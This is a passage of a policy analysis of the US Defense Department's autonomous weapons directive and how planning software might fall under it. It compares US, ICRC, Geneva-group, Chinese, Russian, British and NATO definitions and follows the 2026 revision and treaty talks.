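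An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and stop its engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It still counts as autonomous because it attacks unless somebody stops it. In some defensive roles, however, operator supervision exempts the weapon from a senior review.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The glossary lists tasks that software may perform in such a weapon:

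- finding, tracking and identifying potential targets;
- alerting operators to them;
- putting selected targets in order of priority;
- choosing the moment to attack ("timing of when to fire");
- guiding the weapon onto a selected target at the end of its flight.

The list is open-ended, but all of it is subject to the condition that "operator control is retained over the decision to select" the targets or target groups.

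Software may therefore rank targets and time the shot without making a weapon autonomous, provided that a person has chosen the targets. The permission to rank covers only *selected* targets, which in the fictional strike cell are the 8 approved ones. The list would cover ranking the other 32 objects only if that counted as identifying potential targets or alerting operators to them. The list does not include changing a plan after someone has approved it.

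Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid using small drones on airfields deep inside Russia, fits the semi-autonomous description fairly well. Noah Tan reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) that operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and that the drones' software could adjust course after losing the radio link, identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact.

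The glossary also classifies "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous. A crew launches such a missile towards a target, and its seeker may switch on only later and lock on to something in its field of view. The crew must use tactics and procedures that maximize the probability that the only targets in view are ones an operator has selected. The directive sets no minimum probability. A missile that homes in on the wrong target is still semi-autonomous, because the category depends on what the crew intended and how they launched it.

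### What a weapon can do and what it is for

United States rules define an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend it to do. Many modern weapons meet both definitions. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must decide whether to attack each target the drone finds, so the Altius is apparently used as a semi-autonomous weapon even though it could operate autonomously.

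For senior review, the directive resolves the overlap by mode of operation. A weapon is exempt from review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. A weapon with both autonomous and manual modes needs review even if commanders expect to use the manual one, unless another exemption applies. Regional commanders must get senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires it.

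The rule is sensible for a weapon whose modes are fixed at the factory. It is harder to apply to software, where an administrator might remove the officer's approval step by changing one setting. The directive does not state whether an autonomous setting counts as a mode if nobody intends to use it. Such a setting probably does not count, because the directive's wording refers to intention.

### When has an operator selected a target?

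A person can select a group of targets at once, but the glossary requires the group to be discrete, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks" or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not qualify. If the strike cell's officer approves an attack on one column of launchers that a drone is watching, the weapon that attacks the column can be semi-autonomous. But if the officer approves attacks on any launcher of that model, a weapon that searches for them is selecting targets itself, and the directive counts it as autonomous.

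The directive also defines target selection, and that definition changed in 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined it as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", while the 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target or group "for engagement". A determination is plainly a decision, but identification could describe a much earlier step, such as software marking a vehicle for attack before any officer has looked at it.

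On that reading, a program that nominates targets for attack would already be selecting them. The rest of the glossary weighs against that reading, since semi-autonomous weapons may identify *potential* targets, and a target that an officer can still reject is only a potential one. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, said it was meant to clarify the language and was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The older wording is the better guide to what both versions mean, but a critic of targeting software could fairly quote the newer one.

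The directive also leaves unclear who counts as the operator. Its glossary defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which describes a drone pilot better than an officer in an operations centre. But in US targeting doctrine, a commander or delegate usually approves the target and the crew carries out the order. Read literally, the directive would treat a target picked by the strike cell's officer as one that no operator had selected. The Pentagon can hardly intend this, because the directive's main standard refers to "commanders and operators" together.

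### What changed in 2023

The list of tasks allowed in a semi-autonomous weapon is the same in both versions, apart from minor wording changes, but several other provisions differ.

| Provision | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | A determination that a target is to be engaged | Identification of a target for engagement |
| Systems that are not weapon systems | No exclusion | Outside the directive |
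| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start selecting new targets | No separate rule |
| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Local defence of crewed bases and platforms, but never selecting people as targets | Defence against equipment only, now including networked defence and the protection of uncrewed vehicles |
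| Waiver for urgent military need | Could not remove the legal review | Can remove any requirement of the senior review |

Dropping the rule on lost communications may have made less difference than it seems. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its radio link would have an autonomous mode, and would need a review for that reason. But the old rule also required designers to prevent weapons from doing this unintentionally, which the 2023 text addresses through general requirements for testing and reliability.

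The 2012 version let the deputy secretary waive the senior review in an emergency, but not the legal review. The 2023 version has no such exception, but elsewhere it still requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. Apparently, the deputy secretary can excuse senior officials in an emergency from confirming that the legal review is complete, but cannot excuse the service from doing it.

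### Does planning software fall outside the rules?

The 2023 directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". It also excludes unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unexploded ordnance, mines and cyber capabilities. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted that the cyber exclusion was carried over from 2012. A software agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network without human help is therefore outside the directive, regardless of the damage it does.

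Whether planning software also falls outside the directive depends on the meaning of "weapon system", which the directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Public editions of that dictionary have long defined the term broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services, personnel and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. A planning program is not a weapon system by itself under this definition, because it includes no weapon, but it could be part of one as equipment that the weapon needs.

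Suppose the strike cell's software ranks targets and drafts orders, an officer approves each order, and aircrews receive it by radio. The Pentagon has a strong case that the software is not part of any weapon system, because the aircraft would fly and fight just as well without it. Even if the software were part of one, the system would be semi-autonomous because the officer chooses the targets.

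Now suppose the cell connects the program directly to armed drones and removes the officer's approval. The program picks a vehicle and the drone attacks it. Together, the program and the drones meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, because they select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Neither meets it alone, since the program has no weapon and the drone attacks only what the program selects. The drone doesn't fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon either, because no operator selected its target.

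An official who assessed the two products separately could conclude that neither needs a senior review. The broad dictionary definition and the directive's purpose of reducing unintended engagements both count against that conclusion. But the directive contains no rule for deciding where one weapon system ends and another begins. This gap matters more when armed forces buy the drone from one company and the software that commands it from another.

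Software outside the directive is still subject to the law of war and to other policies. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, refer to its "AI capabilities" in general. They require personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care, staff to be able to understand and audit the technology, and the department to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But if planning software is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not require senior officials to approve it or developers to follow the directive's testing rules.

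### Limits on time and area

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Engagements must also stay within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which the directive does not list.

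For example, under the rule, a drone sent to search one valley for half an hour must end the search or request operator input if it finds nothing in that time. If a target drives over the ridge into the next valley, the drone may not follow without operator input. In the strike cell, each approval already sets an area and a time window, and those are the limits the weapon must stay within.

The directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander could intend a weapon to search a whole province for a week, and it would comply with the rule by doing so, even though the commander would know very little about what it might encounter there. The rule also doesn't specify which objects the weapon may attack within the area.

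The 2023 version softens this requirement slightly. Testing and training must now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will keep to their limits, whereas the 2012 version used the word "ensure". The new wording is more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

### The senior review

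Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development begins and again before fielding, which means putting it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Prototypes count as fielded if forces use them in operations.

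At the first review, the officials verify that the design would let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, would keep the weapon to the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that there are plans for realistic testing and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, tests must have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

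Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again targeting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

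The Patriot air defence system in its auto-fire mode would probably qualify under the second exemption when it defends a base against incoming missiles. An armed drone that searches for vehicles behind enemy lines would not qualify under any of the four exemptions.

A new version of an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside what officials approved. The directive gives no test for how different an algorithm has to be. The review requirement would be demanding for a weapon that relied on a language model, because suppliers replace their models often and a new model can behave differently on the same task.

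Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. Officials must keep a record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not require them to publish it. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a service or agency asks. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

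### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". According to Tan, the vagueness is deliberate, and the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the weapon and the setting. For example, a crew defending a ship against a dozen missiles has seconds to act, while a staff planning to bomb a bridge has days.

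A weapon can meet this standard even if no person approves each attack. The relevant judgement may come earlier, when a commander decides to send a particular weapon into a particular area for an hour, knowing what is likely to be there. If the directive required a person to approve every engagement, it would forbid the weapons it defines as autonomous, and the senior review of such weapons would have no purpose. Horowitz confirmed in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

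Pentagon officials still use the phrase. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 article from the Washington news site NOTUS, quotes a defence official saying that policy ensured a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to the official, Directive 3000.09 holds that a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. This may be true of what US forces do, but it is wrong as an account of the directive.

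Tan thinks the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied using one. The directive alone cannot support that reading, because it sets out how officials would authorise such a weapon, and they do not announce which weapons they have approved. On language models, the Congressional Research Service found no public indication that the Pentagon uses Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon system.

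### The overdue revision

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered a review every year to keep up with what AI systems can do. The earlier versions had been in force for ten and three years without a fixed date for revision.

No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026. The Pentagon announced the previous revision in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. It may have finished the new one without releasing it, or it may be late. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

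Meanwhile, the department has gone ahead with plans for a new headquarters for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Its mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operational capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress and the public do not know what the revised rules will require, though officials designing the command may.

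Trump's memorandum only hints at what the update will say. The update must promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it must fit a general policy of faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy requires AI to be reliable and controllable, where "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A person who supervises a weapon and can stop it would meet that definition without approving any attack in advance. The memorandum does not mention the definition of an autonomous weapon system, so Hegseth could widen it, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

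In a letter to Hegseth of 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected to the hasty rewrite, which he feared would shorten testing and lead to the deaths of US troops or civilians. He also warned that the United States might lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, and that an enemy might deliberately cause one by tampering with a poorly tested weapon. Two of his six questions covered AI decision support as well as weapons. In one of them, he asked how the update would stop mistaken targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire. Gallego told NOTUS about a week later that Hegseth's office had not replied.

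Horowitz, who had since left the Pentagon, was calmer. He told NOTUS that his team had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He has a stake in that text, but he also wanted Congress to write into law that humans have a central role in decisions to use force, which suggests that he did not think a directive was enough by itself.

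### How far should the rules reach?

Three proposals would change how the rules treat software that plans or commands attacks. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want a wider definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan would keep the Pentagon's existing categories and define their terms more precisely. A provision drafted for the House's annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI that influences decisions to use force, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. The proposals would treat the strike cell's software differently.

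| Rule or proposal | Software that ranks targets and drafts orders for the officer | Software that sends its own orders to armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Probably outside | An autonomous weapon system if officials treat the software and drones as one system |
| Bondar and Mande | Outside their proposed definition, though possibly within their broader description of its scope | An autonomous weapon system |
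| Tan | For the Pentagon to clarify | For the Pentagon to clarify |
| House provision | Within the new guidelines | Within the new guidelines |

**Bondar and Mande** argue that the directive's phrase "select and engage" describes a function, so it should not matter whether a munition or a program performs it. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including "the software that commands one and directs the force". By "agent" they mean anything that acts, from a missile to a command system. Their main reason is that the decision to attack is moving out of the drone and into the orchestration software above it, so a rule that covered only the drone would lead to testing and review of the wrong component.

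This would close the gap that opens when officials assess a program and a drone separately. It would have little immediate effect on software such as Ukraine's Delta, because people still choose the targets. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to experiment with autonomous weapons now, build the best orchestration software before its rivals do, and regularly evaluate how the systems behave and fail.

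The paper describes the reach of its definition in two inconsistent ways. The definition covers agents that can select and engage targets, but the paper adds that it would also cover any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that summarises drone footage can lead to a kill if an officer relies on its summary, but it doesn't select or engage targets. The broader version would go well beyond the modest clarification in the first and classify much of the Pentagon's intelligence software as autonomous weapons, which would need approval from three senior officials before anyone could use them.

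Even the modest version would be hard to administer, because orchestration software such as Delta gains applications one at a time. If it were classed as an autonomous weapon system, each substantial change to its algorithms could require a new senior review. The Pentagon would then have to either accept slow updates or set a high bar for what counts as substantial.

Tan thinks it would be more useful to clarify terms that officials already use, and illustrates the problem with a swarm of drones. A brigade launches the swarm against a specific formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, somebody has to answer for the choice of each tank, and it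 is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original attack can be held responsible if one of those choices is unlawful.

The limits on time and area would keep the swarm inside the zone the commander had in mind, but they would not be enough to establish that a tank found behind a barn came from the original formation. A rule could require the drones to track each vehicle continuously from the moment of approval. That rule would be clear, but jamming or thick cloud could make it impossible to follow. A looser rule would be more useful in battle but would bring the weapon closer to hunting for a class of target.

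Tan identifies the problem with planning software but proposes no text. He cites the company Scale AI, which uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI agents that plan, test and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where these agents fall in the Pentagon's categories, and Tan wants the update to clarify this. Bondar and Mande could reply that precise terms will not help if the directive applies only to weapons and the Pentagon decides an agent is not part of one.

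**The House provision**, which came from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, covers the most software. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to the wording quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its examples include operational planning, target development, weaponeering and recommendations to engage. The provision would cover all the work that the strike cell's software does for its officer.

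A covered planning program would face milder consequences than under the Bondar and Mande proposal. It would not count as an autonomous weapon, and the quoted wording does not require the three senior officials to approve it. The Pentagon would decide what the guidelines contain, so they could impose strict testing or offer only general advice.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the provision a "big change" because it would set rules for the kind of strike planning that he says AI supported in Iran. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, agreed that such uses need oversight from Congress, but worried that restrictions written for today's software would remain after the software improved. Speaking about AI policy in general, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that he expects new inventions to overtake it within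 six months.

The words "materially influence" could also be hard to apply. A cloud forecast can determine whether an aircraft flies, and a fuel delivery schedule can determine which targets are within reach. The House text covers only systems *intended* to influence decisions about force, which should exclude most logistics software. Officials would still need a way to judge how much influence is material, and a ranking that officers nearly always accept may have far more influence than its designers intended.

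The provision was not yet law in autumn 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), one day before Trump ordered the Pentagon's own revision. By mid-October the full House had passed a version, but the Senate's had got only as far as its armed services committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate committee's bill would instead require appropriate human judgment when AI is used in attack planning. The subcommittee's wording may not survive when the two chambers agree on a single text. If it does, Hegseth may have to revise the directive again soon after finishing the update that Trump ordered.

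## What do other states and international bodies count as an autonomous weapon?

Most governments and international bodies share the Pentagon's basic idea that an autonomous weapon picks a target and attacks it without a person's help. They differ on details that determine whether planning software could ever count. China's criteria are so narrow that few weapons, if any, would meet them. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a much wider text in Geneva, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Read literally, it could cover some software that only feeds information to weapons.

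Whether planning software counts as an autonomous weapon depends mostly on three features of the definition: which functions the system must perform automatically, whether it must apply force itself, and what human actions would exclude it.

### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, defines autonomous weapon systems in its May 2021 position as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches on or launches the weapon, it triggers its own strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

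Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the Israeli Harpy works this way. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, scans for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

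A planning program cannot meet the ICRC's definition by itself, because it applies no force. A weapon falls outside the definition if a person chooses the specific target. If software ranks a list of targets, an officer picks a radar from it, and a crew bombs the radar, nobody has used an autonomous weapon under this definition. But Blanchard and Bruun note the ICRC's warning that decision support systems may weaken the judgements about context and value that the law requires of people.

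The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. On 25 August 2026 it renewed a joint appeal with the United Nations for bans and restrictions, though not for a blanket ban (Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026)).

In a more recent position paper, the ICRC treats the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon. At that point, users must satisfy themselves that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it operates, will be lawful. Sari thinks this is impossible. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that they are attacking a military objective, and he argues that this duty applies to the particular object. A user may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the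 thing a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. People can finish checking the object before launch if a person picks it, but with the Harpy, the machine has to do the last part of the check.

Sari concludes that the law allows machines to do some of this work, but the ICRC disagrees. Whoever is right, Sari's argument gives a practical reason to draw the line at the choice of a specific object. In the fictional strike cell, the officer can examine a particular vehicle before approving the attack, but not if software picks the vehicle after the approval.

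### The Geneva text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days to discuss elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft called the "rolling text". The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the group had stopped the clock.

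The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without the operator intervening in any of these three functions.

A system is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the specific target, or specific group of targets, that it attacks. A United Nations transcript records the chair's explanation that a specific group is one the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they only approve a category in advance and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system is still autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, using the example of a formation of enemy tanks.

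The two texts differ on whether intended use matters. The directive can treat a weapon as semi-autonomous because of how its users mean to use it. In Geneva, the chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered wording about a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. The Altius drone, which can fly a whole mission alone, would probably count as autonomous under this capability test.

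Suppose the strike cell connects its planning program to armed drones but keeps the officer's approval step. The arrangement would probably count as semi-autonomous under the US directive if nobody intends to run it without the officer. Under the Geneva text, the program and the drones together might be an autonomous weapon if an administrator could remove the approval step by changing one setting. The chair did not say whether a function users have locked still counts as a capability. If it does, many drones that people now control closely will count as autonomous weapons, and their owners are unlikely to accept that.

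How closely software must be tied to a weapon is also uncertain. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which, according to Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), left out anything a weapon could work without. A weather station can send useful data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together, though the chair told the group that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this because in a modern network one sensor may detect a target, a separate program may validate it and any of several weapons may attack it. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say beforehand which programs belong to the weapon.

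His reading is possible, but it probably goes further than the group intended. If the strike cell's software sends a draft order to the officer, who approves it and radios an aircrew, people choose the target and deliver the force, so the whole arrangement falls outside the text, however much the software contributed. Sari's concern applies mainly to networks that can already attack without anyone's approval. The text could cover an analysis program in such a network, even one several steps away from the drone.

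The word "identify" could create a loophole. If a system must identify, select and engage targets by itself to count as autonomous, a government could argue that a system falls outside the definition because an analyst labels the vehicles on a screen, even if software then decides which of them to attack. The group dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December. The chair then added a subparagraph to ease fears that it would narrow the description, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organization that follows the talks. Sari wanted the group to use only "select" and "engage", with selection understood to include identification, so that a token human contribution could not exclude a system from the definition. The final text kept all three verbs.

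### What the text requires

The report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the final negotiations removed, including references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria, which also wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

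A paragraph directing states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully was removed a day earlier. The chair explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations could not accept "shall", and that "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

For language models, the most important requirements lost may be explainability and traceability. It is hard to establish why a model recommended one target over another, so a rule requiring that explanation could have kept such models out of autonomous weapons for some time.

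The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* also recommended measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. The measures would not have covered an officer who relied too heavily on a planning program, although automation bias is at least as serious when a person approves software's suggestions as when a person supervises a weapon.

Even the agreed text is not binding. Türkiye stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations, that its description of autonomous weapons may change later, and that control need not mean constant, direct human control. A state can therefore accept the description while keeping its own national definition.

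### China, Russia, Britain and NATO

In 2018 China gave the Geneva group a list of five characteristics of an autonomous weapon. The weapon must be lethal, carry out its whole task without human intervention or control, and be impossible to stop once it has started. It must also kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings and develop beyond what people expected. In 2022 China called systems with these features "unacceptable" and distinguished them from acceptable ones, which people can suspend at any time.

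A working off switch is therefore enough to take a weapon out of China's unacceptable class. The Harpy would also fall outside it, since it attacks only radars that match its library, and a planning program would be even further outside. China can support a ban on such weapons while giving up almost no military capability, because no army has much use for a weapon that attacks anything and can't be stopped. China nevertheless joined the consensus on the September report, which has no such requirements.

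Russia has described lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed technical means, other than munitions, that carry out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. Even with support missions included, this describes a machine in the field and does not fit a program in a headquarters. The exception for munitions could also exclude loitering weapons such as the Harpy, which destroy themselves when they attack. At a September 2026 meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but said that each state should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing case for new prohibitions.

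The British government has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2022 it said that systems which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. That involvement may consist of supervision during an attack or of limits that people set beforehand. Whether a system is acceptable therefore depends on the quality of the human role and on the setting. A drone that finds and attacks targets on its own in an empty stretch of sea might be acceptable. The policy is less clear about an officer who approves twenty attacks a minute, because one could argue that such rapid approval is not appropriate involvement.

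British doctrine from 2017 used a different test, which counted a system as autonomous if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action. At the time, such systems seemed well in the future. Part of this ability is now ordinary, because a language-model agent can take a commander's written intent and work out a plan. By the 2017 test, a planning agent that controls no weapon comes closer to being autonomous than a Harpy, which understands no instructions.

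NATO's glossary similarly defines an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to achieve goals within set parameters, using what it has learned and an evolving picture of its situation, and that may behave unpredictably. The definition is not specific to weapons and does not mention force, so an agent that replans a mission could be autonomous in this sense without being an autonomous weapon. NATO's principles for responsible AI, which include lawfulness, traceability and the ability to switch a system off, apply to the agent either way.

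| Definition | Functions that must be automatic | Must the system apply force? | What takes a system out | Planning software that sends its own orders to armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Selecting targets and applying force | Yes | A person chooses the specific target | Inside, if taken together with the drones |
| Geneva report, 2026 | Identifying, selecting and engaging | Yes, with the capacity to kill | Attackers choose a specific target or group | Inside, if taken together with the drones |
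| China, 2018 and 2022 | The whole task, plus learning beyond expectations | Yes, lethally and indiscriminately | Any means of stopping it, among others | Outside, if anyone can stop it |
| Russia | The whole mission | Not necessarily, since support missions count | Any operator involvement | Unclear; the drones might count, but munitions do not |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Identifying, selecting and attacking | Yes | Human involvement that suits the context | Unacceptable if human involvement is inadequate |
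| NATO | Deciding and acting towards goals | No | No rule specific to weapons | Autonomous, but NATO has no separate weapon class |

None of the weapon definitions covers a program that ranks targets and drafts orders for an officer who really makes the choice. The definitions differ when the officer's choice becomes a formality. Under the British wording, that can affect whether the program is covered. The ICRC's and the Geneva group's definitions depend on who chose the target and don't specify how carefully the choice must be made.

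### Where the talks stand

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its parties according to Human Rights Watch. The convention does not make decisions by vote, so a majority was not enough to start negotiations under it.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ran into the morning of Saturday the 21st. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty and followed the negotiations closely, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed alternatives to its key wording. Supporters gave up the promise of a protocol, then settled for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft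 still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those terms, and by 3.30 they had been removed.

States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to Russia and the United States. Løvold's account of the last hours mentions only Russian objections, although the earlier concessions were meant to win over both governments.

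The UN General Assembly can act by majority. In December 2025 more than 150 states voted for a resolution that called for completing the Geneva elements with a view to future negotiations, but Russia and the United States voted against it. Supporters of a treaty could now take the matter to the Assembly or negotiate among themselves. Either route might produce rules quickly, but probably without some of the states that build the most capable weapons.

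Decision support has never been a formal topic in the weapons talks. Nadibaidze explains in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that this is because, in theory, a person makes the decision and the software only helps. The September report could include a planning program as part of a weapon, but it still sets no rules for software that advises people.

### The talks on military AI in general

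Governments discuss planning software mainly in separate forums that cover all military AI. None of these forums has produced binding rules.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including programs that rank targets but are not attached to a weapon. Endorsing states say they should test such systems for clearly defined uses, have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences, and train staff to understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias. These commitments apply more directly to the strike cell's software than most of the Geneva text. But the declaration provides for no inspections or penalties, and each government judges its own compliance.

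The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that more than 60 countries signed the blueprint, including the United States. China had endorsed the Hague declaration but did not sign the blueprint.

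The third summit, held in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was meant to turn the earlier principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its "Pathways to Action", and the United States and China did not. Support fell as the commitments became more practical, which suggests that many governments had been comfortable with the earlier documents because they demanded little.

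The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 and asked the Secretary-General to collect views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC and a group of researchers in Denmark wrote about decision support in response. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe a new forum that has since come out of the UN discussions. The Assembly's work has so far given states a place to discuss planning software but no agreed standard for it.

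### Three options for decision support

Blanchard and Bruun of SIPRI say governments could bring decision support into the talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process for it, or take no specific approach.

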